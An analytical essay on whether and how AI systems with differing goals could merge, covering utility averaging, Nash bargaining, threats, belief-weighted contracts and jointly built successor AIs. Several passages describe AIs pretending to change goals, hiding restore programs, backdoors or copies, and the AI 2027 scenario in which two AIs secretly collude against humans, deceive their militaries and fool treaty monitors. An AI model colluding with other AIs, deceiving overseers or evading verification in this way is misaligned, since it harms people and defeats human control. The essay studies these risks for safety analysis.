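Merging offers much less when the goals have nothing in common. If paperclips and thumbtacks require the same steel, no design can give both AIs more than half of it. Merging can still free the resources they would have used for defence and enforcement. If each AI would have used a tenth of its steel to guard its border and monitor its rival, merging raises the share of the total steel that goes to its goal from 0.45 to 0.5. Alexander adds that some materials may suit paperclips better and others thumbtacks, and a merged AI could put each to its best use without bargaining. It would also present a united front to outsiders.

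Those savings may not justify the risk. Suppose a party betrayed during the merger would be left with nothing. In the steel example, each AI should merge only if it is more than 90 percent confident that the other won't betray it, since 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9. In the forest example, with the same defence costs, 56 percent confidence would be enough. AIs with unrelated goals might therefore keep a guarded border, unless the alternative to merging was war.

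As in the territorial dispute, the gain from a deal shrinks if the parties value each other's losses. If A and B each subtract half of the other's result from their own, the gain from merging in the forest example falls from 0.3 to 0.15. If they subtract all of it, the gain disappears. The same problem arises if one AI wants paperclips and another wants to rid the universe of them, because any outcome that is better for one is worse for the other. The second AI may even prefer a war that destroys paperclip factories.

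Spite can be exploited, however. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical AI that wants to maximize paperclips and expects to meet enemies. It visibly changes its goals so that it hates green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal.

### Would AIs coordinate more cheaply than people?

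Dai made a broader claim in his 2019 *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. He thought AIs would probably be able to coordinate with each other much more easily than people can, and on a larger scale, for example by merging their utility functions.

His argument relies on how much people lose through conflicting interests. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, gives the example of a monopolist who would like to charge each customer slightly less than the most that customer would pay. Customers won't truthfully reveal that amount, so the monopolist sets a price that drives some of them away, and worthwhile sales are lost. Copies of one AI with the same goals could ask each other and get honest answers. *What fully automated firms will look like* applies this to Google, in a scenario where copies of an AI version of its chief executive,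 Sundar Pichai, replace 30,000 middle managers.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that shared goals don't remove every obstacle to coordination. At the large companies where he had worked, he shared the company's goals but couldn't easily understand its plans because they were too large and complicated. Dai answered that a huge organization of AIs could let each division run like a separate company, with someone at the top looking for the rare cases where coordinating them would be worthwhile. Shah came to agree that conflicting interests were the larger problem. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because the economist Robin Hanson had remarked that even people with identical values can coordinate badly.

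This exchange makes it plausible that an AI would run smoothly after a merger, but it doesn't show that two AIs with different goals would manage to merge. They would first have to agree on terms and avoid being cheated, and a more capable AI may be better at both detecting lies and telling them.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. Developers mostly train AI systems as though the world were a fixed source of feedback, but once in use, those systems change how everyone around them behaves, so the world no longer matches the one they trained for. Trivedi and colleagues argue that even an extremely capable system built this way is unlikely to be cooperative, because cooperation requires several parties to settle on one of many possible arrangements while each adapts to the others. They recommend testing AI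 against counterparts that adapt.

Dai expects the opposite in the long run, because designers can explore many more kinds of mind than evolution has, and those that coordinate well will have an advantage. Both could be right, since the first very capable AIs might be poor at cooperating and later ones much better. But if the first ones had already fought, later cooperation would not undo the damage.

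### AI systems without a utility function

Dai's formula assumes that each AI has a utility function to average. Critics of his thesis pointed out that a neural network's goals may be spread through it in a form that nobody can extract.

Researchers have tested whether language models at least choose as if they had a utility function. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers X to Y and Y to Z but also Z to X. Larger models produced fewer cycles, and in the largest the rate was below 1 percent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking to each of seven newer models on each of four subjects. On average, the rankings correctly predicted 94 percent of the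 choices set aside for testing. But the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that the remaining inconsistencies can't be explained by a single ranking with independent random errors. Suppose a model chooses X over Y 70 percent of the time and Y over Z 80 percent of the time. If it had one underlying ranking and made only such errors, it should choose X over Z at least 80 percent of the time. Every model tested broke this rule significantly on every dataset. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that results in this field vary with the prompt, the subject and the model version, and concludes that they are not evidence of a stable utility function.

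These findings are compatible, because one ranking can predict most of a model's choices even if several rankings determine them. But a merger also depends on how strongly each AI prefers one outcome to another. An AI might prefer a forest planet to a mixed planet and a mixed planet to one with only libraries. This order is the same whether the mixed planet is worth 0.8 to it or 0.4, yet merging to build mixed planets beats an even division only in the first case. The AI would have to reveal the strength of its preferences, perhaps through choices between gambles, and it might have an incentive to exaggerate.

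Dai replied to his critics that an AI wouldn't have to write its goals down as a formula. Two AIs could each isolate the part of their network that evaluates outcomes, and the merged AI could be optimized for a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. Mazeika and colleagues report that language models do contain internal representations of utility, but that doesn't mean anyone could detach such a representation and safely use it to control another system. Dai also argued that merging would give AIs that could separate out their goals an advantage over those that couldn't, provided that the former were nearly as capable.

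His most general reply is that two AIs could negotiate and build a successor with compromise values even if neither had a utility function. This seems right, so the objection doesn't rule out merging, but it does remove much of the original proposal's appeal. Two AIs with explicit formulas could check that the new formula was the agreed average, whereas two neural networks would have to judge whether a third had roughly the values they had discussed.

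A single AI could also expand without a handshake. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* suggests that copies of one AI, all loyal to the same person, could take over much larger parts of the economy than any company controls today. This would not require an explicit utility function, but it would not settle a conflict between rivals either.

### Why an agent would agree to change its goals

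Another objection is that an AI can be expected to resist any change to its goals. As Miller and colleagues explain, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips will judge a switch to making thumbtacks by how many paperclips would result, and will normally decide against it.

But an AI may accept a change to its goals as part of a deal. Suppose the paperclip AI values a war at 0.5 and the merger at 0.6. Caring partly about thumbtacks then leads to more paperclips, so the AI should agree *because* it wants paperclips. Miller and colleagues identify three conditions that such a change would usually require: the AI must expect to do better by its old goals, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe its new goals at least partly. An AI much stronger than everyone else does not meet the second condition, so it has no reason to change.

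The third condition is hard to satisfy because the paperclip AI would do even better if it only pretended to change. It might hide a program that would later restore its old goals, then sincerely adopt the new ones. Its partner would have to search for such a program. The AI would have to search too, because under its new goals it would no longer want to change back, and it might not remember hiding the program.

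A series of goal changes can also go badly wrong. Miller and colleagues imagine that a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI merge their goals with equal weight, then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Suppose war would leave them with 40 units of each product, while giving in would lead to 120 units of thumbtacks and no paperclips. By their merged goals, war is worth 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 40 = 40 and giving in is worth 0.5 × 120 = 60, so they give in. The original paperclip AI now hates paperclips, even though each of the two changes it agreed to was sensible when it was made.

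It could have protected itself by insisting, at the first merger, that it would never accept a later change that was worse by its original goals. But a partner may worry that any special protection for the old goals will make the new ones easier to undo.

Building a new AI avoids some of these difficulties, since neither original has to alter itself. Dai thought it would be much easier to check an AI while it was being built than to prove what code an existing AI was running. If a group of AIs modified themselves instead, they might need a trusted third party to verify the changes, and the last two would have no third party left. Even with a new AI, each side would still have to show that it had handed everything over and kept no secret copy of itself. Governments would have to use a new system because they can't rewrite what their citizens want.

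### What happens to people if only some of the AIs share their values

Hanson has argued that people could live safely alongside much more capable AIs if the AIs kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. In *Strategic implications*, Dai objected that AIs able to merge wouldn't need laws to keep the peace. People would then have to rely on the merged AI's goals for their safety.

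AISafety.info suggests that if at least one of the merging AIs were aligned with humans, the result might be acceptable for humanity, depending on what the other AIs wanted. People might live quite well on planets designed for both forests and humans, but they would get no such benefit from sharing with an AI that wanted only paperclips. If none of the AIs shared human values, the compromise would give those values no weight. AISafety.info therefore warns against relying on several misaligned AIs to keep each other in check, because they might merge instead.

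AIs that merge might also leave out the AI that represents people. Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a critique of Alexander's essay, notes that two superintelligences could make a handshake only with each other. Suppose there are three equally strong AIs and only one is aligned. If all three merged with equal weights, human values would get a third of the weight. But if the other two merged first, the aligned AI would face an opponent twice as strong. In some models of combat, the odds of winning depend on the square of each side's strength, so the aligned AI's chance of winning would fall from a third to a fifth, and it would bargain from a weaker position.

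Human control could be a reason to exclude the aligned AI. Many safety researchers want AI to be *corrigible*, meaning that people can shut it down or change how it works. Dai argues that a corrigible AI seemingly couldn't merge with an AI that isn't corrigible or that answers to different people. A partner would have little reason to give up its resources if a human could later rewrite the merged AI's goals. A government might then have to choose between keeping control of its AI and joining the deal.

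Competition for allies could erode human values even in an AI that started out with them. Miller and colleagues point out that if Bill devotes half of his concern to not betraying his friends, and Cindy devotes slightly more than half of hers, then Cindy is the better ally, other things being equal. If many AIs were struggling to survive, each might keep giving more weight to being a good ally and less to its original goals, until those goals had almost no weight left. The AIs could agree to limit this shift, but each would fear that the others were secretly making themselves more attractive allies.

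## How weights, threats and differing beliefs set the terms of a merger

Two AIs that trusted each other completely would still have to decide how much each one's goals should count after they merged. Dai's formula represents this with a single number, the weight w. The main argument for using a weighted sum comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who was thinking about how societies should judge policies.

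### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose that a group and its members all maximize expected utility and agree on the probabilities, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, showed that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members'. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler note in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004) that somewhat stronger conditions guarantee that every weight is positive.

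*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, contains a version that fits mergers more closely. A plan for the merged AI is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximizes some weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities. Each plan can be drawn as a point on a graph, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. The AI can also choose between two plans by lottery, which makes every point on the line between them available, so the points fill a shape with no dents in its edge. Pareto optimal plans lie on the outer edge, where a ruler can be laid against any point without cutting into the shape, and the ruler's slope gives the weights.

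Two AIs that take every available shared gain will therefore build something that acts as if it were maximizing a weighted sum, even if they never discuss weights. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and the weights have no fixed meaning because utility has no natural unit. If A multiplied all its utilities by ten, the merged AI would count A's goals ten times as heavily unless the parties cut A's weight to match. They would first have to agree on a scale, for example by counting the worst outcome as 0 and control of everything as 1.

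### Why a weight of 0.6 does not give a 60 percent share

Suppose A and B merge with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and have one resource to divide, such as steel, which each values in proportion to the amount used for its goals. If a fraction x goes to A's goals, the weighted sum is 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x), or 0.4 + 0.2x. This is largest when x is 1, so the merged AI uses all the steel for A's goals. It would do the same with weights of 0.51 and 0.49. With equal weights, it would have no reason to prefer any division over another.

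The result changes if each extra ton of steel is worth less than the one before.

| How each party values a share x | A's share with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|
| In proportion to x | 100% |
| As the square root of x | 69% |
| As the logarithm of x | 60% |

Strongly diminishing returns can also make the exact weights unimportant. In Critch's main example, Alice and Bob own a robot that divides a cake between them, and each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. The robot cuts the cake in half as long as each person's weight is between one-third and two-thirds. Critch suggests very slightly adjusting the utility functions of parties whose goals don't have diminishing returns so that they do, which would make each party lose very little.

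The parties could instead fix the shares by instructing the merged AI to use 60 percent of the steel for A's goals whatever happens. This is easy to check but rigid, because the AI would have to keep using 60 percent for A's goals even if most of them became impossible. A planet that holds both forests and libraries would also be hard to count toward either party's share.

A lottery is more flexible. If A values steel in proportion to the amount, a 0.6 chance of all the steel is worth as much to A as 60 percent of it. Most governments would refuse to stake everything on one draw, but for some pairs of goals nothing else works. Dai gives the example of one AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples. Each values the future at 1 if its product fills at least 60 percent of the universe and at 0 otherwise, so an even split is worth 0 to both.

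Averaging the two AIs' utility functions doesn't help them merge. Suppose a full effort to make paperclips would succeed with probability 0.95, and a full effort to make staples with probability 0.94. A merged AI that weighted the two goals equally would make only paperclips, because that effort is slightly more likely to succeed. The staple AI can foresee this, so it won't merge. It would agree to a coin toss, which gives it a 0.47 chance of success, but the merged AI would have to prefer the toss to making paperclips. An agent that maximizes expected utility can't, because the value of a coin toss is the average of the values of its two outcomes, which can't exceed the higher one.

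This was one of Dai's two reasons for thinking that rational AIs might merge only into an irrational one. They could avoid this by tossing the coin first and then building an ordinary AI with the winner's goal, but the loser could back out, as with Powell's weighted coin. To prevent that, the toss would have to happen inside a machine that neither could stop. Critch's model allows this, since the machine can draw a random number at the start and follow the chosen plan from then on.

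### How fallbacks determine the split

A machine that serves A and ignores B is Pareto optimal, as Critch points out, but B would never help to build it. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over what each would get without a deal.

In the territorial dispute described at the start, the prize is worth 1 and the fallbacks are 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, which leaves a surplus of 0.2. The Nash solution gives 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, sharing the surplus equally. Each side gains 0.1, so the product of the gains is 0.01. If A took 0.65, the gains would be 0.15 and 0.05, and the product would fall to 0.0075. Nash showed that his solution is the only rule that always gives a Pareto optimal result, treats parties in identical positions identically, ignores the scale of each party's utilities, and gives the same result when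 deals it would not have chosen become unavailable.

With goals like these, the 60–40 split corresponds to equal weights, because any other weights would give everything to one side. A gets more than B because its fallback is better. Equal weights leave the merged AI indifferent between divisions, so the parties would still need fixed shares or a lottery to make it deliver 60–40.

The rule also favours a party that doesn't mind risk. Suppose both fallbacks are 0, A's utility is proportional to its share of the territory, and B's utility is the square root of its share. The Nash solution then gives A two-thirds of the territory. An AI that could make itself indifferent to risk before the talks, or appear to be, would get better terms.

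### Buying a better position with a threat

A can improve its share by making B's fallback worse. Suppose A spends 0.05 of its own resources on a weapon that would cut what B could expect from a war from 0.3 to 0.1. A's own fallback drops to 0.45, and the total left to divide drops to 0.95. The surplus over the two fallbacks is now 0.95 − 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.4, which the two sides split equally. A ends up with 0.65 and B with 0.30. A has gained 0.05, B has lost 0.10, and 0.05 was wasted on a weapon that nobody uses. In general, A gains from building a weapon if it reduces B's fallback by more than twice the resources A spends on it.

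B may be able to build the same kind of weapon. The table gives A's share first and B's second.

| | B builds no weapon | B builds a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds no weapon** | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.45 |
| **A builds a weapon** | 0.65, 0.30 | 0.55, 0.35 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which building the weapon is defecting, and it arises even though A and B are certain to reach a deal. Rivals who expect to merge may therefore still have an arms race first.

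One reply is that sensible parties would skip the race and settle as though they had run it. If only A can build the weapon, they could bargain from the fallbacks the weapon would have produced, 0.45 for A and 0.1 for B, while keeping the whole prize. A would then get 0.675 and B 0.325, and both would do better than if A built the weapon.

The arithmetic is right, but B has to believe that A could build the weapon at that price and that it would work. A has a reason to exaggerate, and Critch lists this as an unsolved problem. Under the Nash solution, a party gains 0.05 for every 0.1 it adds to its claimed fallback, if the other side believes the claim. If A and B each add slightly more than 0.1, their combined claims exceed the whole prize and there is no deal. A could prove its abilities by building part of the weapon, but that would bring back some of the waste. The devices DiGiovanni and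 Clifton describe, which reveal secrets only to a committed counterpart, would help more.

If the settlement depends on what each side could build, each side also gains by expanding its capacity to build. In the example, having the option raises A's share from 0.6 to 0.675, so A would spend up to 0.075 on the laboratories and factories that provide it. The reply therefore seems sound for weapons that both sides already know how to make, but much weaker for rivals whose abilities are still growing, as they would be in a race to AGI.

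### Telling bargaining from extortion

B could refuse to make concessions to threats by always bargaining as though its fallback were still 0.3. If A knew this, it would gain nothing by building the weapon. B would have to commit to this policy before A committed to the threat, which could start a race to commit first. B would also need a way to tell threats from legitimate refusals, since A is entitled to walk away from a bad deal.

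A plausible test is whether A would have taken the same step if B could not respond. The weapon fails because it makes A worse off unless B gives something up. But an army that A keeps to deter a third country passes, even though it also worsens B's position.

The original fallbacks raise the same question, because they are what each side expects from a war. Suppose A and B are at peace and each holds half of the territory. If peace is the fallback, any new division would leave one side worse off, so B keeps its half. If war is the fallback, B gets only 0.4 of the territory. B would be giving up 0.1 to prevent a war that is worth no more to A than the half it already has. The Nash solution takes the fallbacks as given, so it can't settle which one is legitimate, and no agreed definition of extortion settles it either.

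### When the parties disagree about the facts

So far A and B have agreed on the odds. In Dai's other example, two AIs find a locked safe. Each gives its own guess at the combination a 0.9 probability of being right, but their guesses differ. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which each AI could otherwise spend on something worth 2, and the contents of the safe are worth 3. Each AI expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its guess, which is more than 2, so each would try.

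If the two AIs merged into one that averaged their beliefs, the merged AI would give each guess a probability of only 0.45. Trying a guess would be worth 1.35, less than the dollar's other use, so the merged AI would leave the safe alone. Both AIs can foresee this, so they would refuse to merge.

Critch found that to be Pareto optimal in such cases, a merged AI must judge how well an action serves each party by that party's own beliefs, so it would value each guess at 2.7 and try both. It must also give more weight over time to the party whose predictions come true.

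Suppose A and B start with weights of 0.5 each, and A puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.9 while B puts it at 0.1. If it rains, the AI multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to rain, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for A and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for B. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1, giving A 0.9 and B 0.1. A second rainy day after the same forecasts would raise A's weight to about 0.99, while a dry one would make the weights equal again.

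Both parties want these terms because each expects to win. In the cake example, Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. Half the cake is worth 20 to each of them, and the whole cake is worth 30. If they agree that Alice gets all of a red cake and Bob gets all of a green one, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove that no robot with fixed weights can give both of them 27. They suggest that treaties could become more attractive in the same way if negotiators made the bets in them explicit.

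If everyone has the same beliefs, the weights never change and Harsanyi's fixed sum is correct. But even small disagreements can shift the weights a lot over time. Suppose A says every day that the chance of rain is 0.6 and B says 0.5, and it rains on 60 percent of days. Starting from equal weights, A has a weight of about 0.88 after 100 days and more than 0.999 after a year. If both parties value resources in proportion to the amount, any lead in weight gives A everything.

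The parties might also try to make their own predictions come true. Critch's rule accounts for the machine's actions, since it compares what happened with what each party expected given those actions. It doesn't account for actions the parties take themselves, so a government that had predicted a border clash could arrange one.

### Mongin's impossibility results

Dai's safe illustrates a general difficulty. In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) asked whether a group whose members differ in both beliefs and values could combine these into one set of probabilities and one utility function, while always preferring whatever all its members preferred. Under some technical conditions, the group can do this only by taking its probabilities or its utilities entirely from one member. If it must also side with a member who has a preference when everyone else is indifferent, it can't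 do this. Mongin later noted an exception for people who have the same probabilities or the same utilities.

Mongin's theorem does not apply to Critch's machine because the value the machine places on an outcome depends on events. The machine gives more weight to A's goals if it rains, for example, whereas the theorem assumes that an outcome is worth the same in any weather. Critch describes the machine as an ordinary rational agent that is unsure which party is right and assumes that whoever is right about the facts is also right about what to pursue. He calls this link between facts and values a fiction, but it means that the merged AI need not be irrational in a way that others could exploit.

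An agreement that depends on contradictory beliefs may not deserve respect. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), Mongin imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end their old way of life, and others because they are sure it won't. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an outsider no reason to build the bridge. Gilboa and colleagues give the example of a duel in which each man values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0. Each prefers to fight if he is at least 85 percent sure that he will win. Both can be that sure, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

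The cake bet has the same flaw. Halving the cake produces a total value of 40, but the bet always produces 30, because one person gets the whole cake and the other gets none. No single estimate of the chance of a red cake would make both Alice and Bob prefer the bet to halving the cake.

Gilboa and colleagues would therefore respect unanimous preferences only where everyone agrees on the probabilities. With that restriction, the group can use a weighted sum of its members' utilities and a weighted average of their beliefs. This seems reasonable for a government choosing on behalf of its citizens, but it works badly for a voluntary merger. Dai's two AIs, for example, refused to build an AI that averages beliefs. Either party can refuse to merge, so a negotiator can't ignore their preferences on the grounds that one of them must be wrong.

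### Sharing evidence before fixing the terms

The parties can at least compare what they know before they bet, so that neither bets in ignorance of the other's information. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back, and then say whether the total number of white balls drawn is likely to be even. Someone who has drawn a white ball will think the other person probably drew a black one, so the total is probably odd. But if both say "odd", both must have drawn white balls, so the total is even and both are wrong, even though each answer was reasonable given what that person had seen.

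*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls this problem "complementary ignorance" and points out that it also affects the restriction Gilboa and colleagues propose, because people may agree on a probability only while their private information differs. Critch's theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If B had evidence that A lacked, A might offer B a larger weight in return for it, but Critch leaves the design of such a trade to future work.

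Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves adds another problem. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that a variant of the Pareto principle conflicts with respect for people's tastes even when they all share the same set of possible probabilities, without settling on one.

### Would the losing party regret the deal?

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested how such terms look to the losing side. A simulated agent crossed a frozen lake for two owners who wanted it to reach different goals. The first owner believed that every move would succeed, and the second believed that one move in five would slip. In one run, where every move succeeded, the agent set out for the second owner's goal but turned towards the first owner's after eight moves. The second owner's estimate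 of its future reward stayed high until the turn and then fell sharply.

Eight successes in a row had a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, under the second owner's beliefs, so it could reasonably think that it had been unlucky and that the agent was abandoning the right goal. In another run, moves could slip, and the first one did. The first owner had considered this impossible, so its weight fell immediately and permanently to zero. A party that overstates its certainty can therefore lose all its weight after a single surprise. Desai and colleagues note that losing parties may be tempted to stop cooperating, and Critch and Russell add that such contracts help only if the parties still uphold them after the bets are settled.

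Forethought separates two kinds of regret. The first is the regret that either side may feel after losing a bet, a risk both accept when they sign. The second, more serious kind comes from discovering that one's reasoning was poor from the start. A government that agreed to the rain terms because of a faulty weather model would feel both, and so might citizens who never saw the forecast.

Regret matters less when AIs merge completely, because the losing AI no longer exists separately to object and the merged AI will carry out the terms. But states that merge keep their populations, who may still object. Critch and Russell leave modeling parties that retain some control to later work.

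Limiting how far the weights can move would reduce the danger while making the deal only slightly less attractive to each party. Suppose A and B value their shares logarithmically, so that their shares equal their weights. Under the rain terms, the winner gets 90 percent and the loser 10 percent. By its own forecast, each party values this gamble as much as a guaranteed share of 72 percent. If they agreed that nobody's share could fall below 20 percent, each would still value the deal at about 70 percent, and the loser would keep twice as much. Forethought similarly suggests limiting how much of their future resources individuals could stake.

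Forethought also proposes a clause that voids a deal if an agreed future AI model judges that the deal was ill-conceived when the parties made it. Such a clause would be hard to apply to a full merger, because the parties would have to keep enough of their assets separable to take them back.

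## Building a joint successor system

Two AIs that have agreed on the terms of a merger still have to carry it out. If only one hands over its assets, it could lose everything. Dai had suggested that both AIs give everything to a third AI they build together. Dai later described a safe way to do this, adapted from an idea Tim Freeman had posted on the same mailing list.

Freeman wanted an AI to be able to prove which program it was running. If one AI, A, sends another, B, a copy of its code, B can't tell whether A is running that code. Freeman proposed that A build a new machine while B watches, load the promised program onto it, give it all of A's resources and then shut itself down. B then knows which program it is dealing with. Dai noticed that if B also gave its resources to the new machine and shut down, A and B would have merged.

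### The procedure and its safeguard

In the discussion below *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a LessWrong post from 2017, the post's author describes such a merger in four steps:

1. The two AIs bargain over a design for the joint AI, using any means of communication.
2. They build it in a place that both can monitor.
3. They gradually transfer all their resources to it.
4. Both shut down, and the new AI pursues their combined goals.

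The author adds that neither AI has to prove that it is rational, because they can design the process so that any cheating helps the other side. Dai suggested a way to at least stop cheating from hurting the honest side. If B fails to transfer its resources, the successor is programmed to act exactly as A would, and if A fails to, exactly as B would. It pursues the compromise only if both transfer their resources.

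In the earlier example, one AI wants forests and the other wants libraries. Each owns half the planets and values a mixed planet at 80 percent of a planet devoted to its own goal. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

| | Successor always builds mixed planets | Successor follows Dai's rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Both transfer** | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| **Only A transfers** | 0.4, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 |
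| **Neither transfers** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Without Dai's rule, B does best by letting A transfer and then keeping its own planets. With the rule, doing this would get B only 0.5, because the successor would cover A's planets in forest, just as A would have done. So A loses nothing by going first and doesn't need to know whether B is honest.

If the transfer is gradual, the successor must also be able to return what it has received. Suppose B has handed over half its planets when A accuses it of cheating. If the successor kept those planets and used them for the forests A wants, A would have a reason to make false accusations.

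Building a joint machine lets rival powers enforce a deal without a court, but they still have to bargain over the terms. The machine can enforce any deal that gives each side at least what it could secure on its own. This is the same range of deals, good and bad, that readable code can enforce.

### What can still go wrong

B might transfer nine tenths of its planets and secretly keep the rest for libraries. It would then get 0.81 instead of 0.8, and A would get 0.76. If discovery would end the merger and return both to 0.5, B should hide planets only if the chance of discovery is below about 3 percent. A hidden copy of B itself would be more dangerous, especially if B had also planted a backdoor in the successor that only the copy could use.

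One commenter on the 2017 post worried that one of the two AIs might stay on after both had agreed to shut down at the same moment. This matters much less if the transfer is complete, since the AI that stayed on would control nothing. The safety of the shutdown therefore depends on how thorough the search for hidden reserves is.

Sabotage of the successor is harder to rule out. B can watch the construction and see which parts go into the machine, but if the successor is a neural network, this doesn't show B what those parts will do. Transferring resources slowly would expose clumsy sabotage while both sides still had most of their assets, but a successor with a hidden goal could behave well until it had received nearly everything.

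Löb's theorem limits what even two AIs of equal ability can prove about a successor. An AI that reasons within a consistent formal system can't prove that everything the system proves is true. It therefore can't prove in general that a successor using the same system will reach only true conclusions. It could prove this of a successor with a weaker system, but then each generation would be weaker than the last. *Self-modification as a game theory problem* argues that building a trustworthy successor and cooperating with a rival are equally hard for this reason. If that is right, an AI that can't yet safely build its own replacement shouldn't expect to build one jointly with a rival.

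The bargaining in the first step can also stall. Suppose A has a secret weapon and wants a larger share because of it. The post's author suggested that B could commit to giving A more if A's evidence checks out. A commenter replied that B would have to reveal its own code, and therefore its own secrets, to make this commitment visible. The commenter thought the two could safely compare strengths only through a neutral machine that already controlled both sides' resources, so they would have to merge before they could finish negotiating the merger. Another commenter added that a weaker side might drag out the talks if it was gaining power in the meantime.

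### A merger disguised as a peace treaty

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) imagines two AIs building a successor while their governments watch. The American system, Agent-5, and the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, have goals their developers never intended. In early 2028 they secretly agree to support each other against humans. Each then persuades its own country's military that the other country is preparing terrifying weapons, and both countries build enormous arsenals.

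In 2029 the AIs propose that both countries replace them with a new AI, Consensus-1, which will supposedly want America and China to flourish. (A different system, the treaty enforcer in AI Futures Project's later scenario, has the same name.) The two AIs design the new system and its hardware together. International monitors watch as America replaces the chips that run Agent-5, and China goes through a similar procedure. But Consensus-1 actually pursues a compromise between the two AIs' own goals. It waits until mid-2030, when it is nearly certain to succeed, and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

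In this story, the procedure fails the people because the monitors can confirm that both countries have installed the same system, but not what its goals are. The monitoring does help the AIs. Under the treaty, they can openly move most of the world's chips to a new system while supervising each other, which would be hard to do in secret.

In the scenario's other ending, DeepCent-2 makes a similar deal with Safer-4, an American system that is loyal to its owners. The new AI's main purpose in this ending is to enforce a treaty. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the transfer in more detail here. Each country replaces its chips a few at a time, so that both finish at about the same time and neither can gain by backing out. They can begin with the most important chips, so that cheating has serious drawbacks early on. They don't have to find every old chip. Once a large majority of chips run the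 new AI, a government that wanted to attack the other country would first have to win a civil war against its own machines.

The same ending shows how hard it is for governments to check an AI that already runs their security. American diplomats say they could prove that DeepCent-2 is disloyal if they had its weights. China suspects a trick and refuses, so the Americans offer tests that China can run itself. DeepCent-2 passes, but the diplomats ask how long it has been in charge of security at the data centres where China ran the tests, because it could have tampered with the results.

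### Would a much stronger AI agree to merge?

In a response to *AI 2027*, Gatlen calls the merger in the race ending implausible. A lead of a few months could make Agent-5 far more intelligent than DeepCent-2, which would then struggle to tell whether Agent-5 was deceiving it about the successor. DeepCent-2 might demand so much compensation for this risk that Agent-5 would refuse. Checking the design properly could also take long enough for humans to become suspicious, or for someone else to build a better AI.

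Gatlen also doubts that the AIs could combine their goals in time, and sees a 90 percent chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values almost perfectly. Agent-5 might never exist, because its predecessor, Agent-4, might stall instead of building a replacement it couldn't be sure of. Gatlen makes clear that these numbers are intuitions.

A weaker AI can still be worth bargaining with. DeepCent-2, the weaker system, might persuade China to bomb American data centres, or convince the world to shut both systems down. Gatlen thinks it about 70 percent likely that Agent-5 would prefer a deal if negotiating had no downside. Instead of merging, the two could hold a lottery for control, with the loser deleted. Suppose a conflict has a 50 percent chance of destroying both, a 40 percent chance of leaving Agent-5 in control and a 10 percent chance of leaving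 DeepCent-2 in control. A lottery that gave Agent-5 an 80 percent chance of winning and DeepCent-2 a 20 percent chance would double each one's chance of ending up in control.

A lottery avoids combining two sets of goals, but somebody still has to run it and delete the loser. The draw is simple to run, since each AI can seal a number from 0 to 99 and a machine can then open both, add them and keep the last two digits. The result is random as long as either AI chose its number at random. To make sure the loser accepts the result, both AIs would have to put their resources under the machine's control beforehand, which raises most of the same problems as building a joint successor.

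How much trust the weaker AI needs depends more on how destructive a war would be than on the gap in power between the two sides. In Gatlen's example, DeepCent-2 has a 10 percent chance without a deal and a 20 percent chance with one. If betrayal would leave it with nothing, it should agree when it is more than 50 percent confident that the other side will keep the deal. If a conflict had only a 5 percent chance of destroying both, and Agent-5 was still four times as likely to win, DeepCent-2 would have a 19 percent chance without a deal and would need 95 percent confidence to agree to one.

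The wider the capability gap, the less confident the weaker side can become. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, DeepCent-2 is mildly superhuman in early 2028, while Agent-5 is far beyond the best humans in every field by mid-2028. It isn't clear how DeepCent-2 could have even 50 percent confidence in a design that Agent-5 helped to write. Gatlen's objection therefore seems strong against this merger, and weaker against one between AIs that are close to equal and have good reason to fear a war.

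### An AGI project owned by several governments

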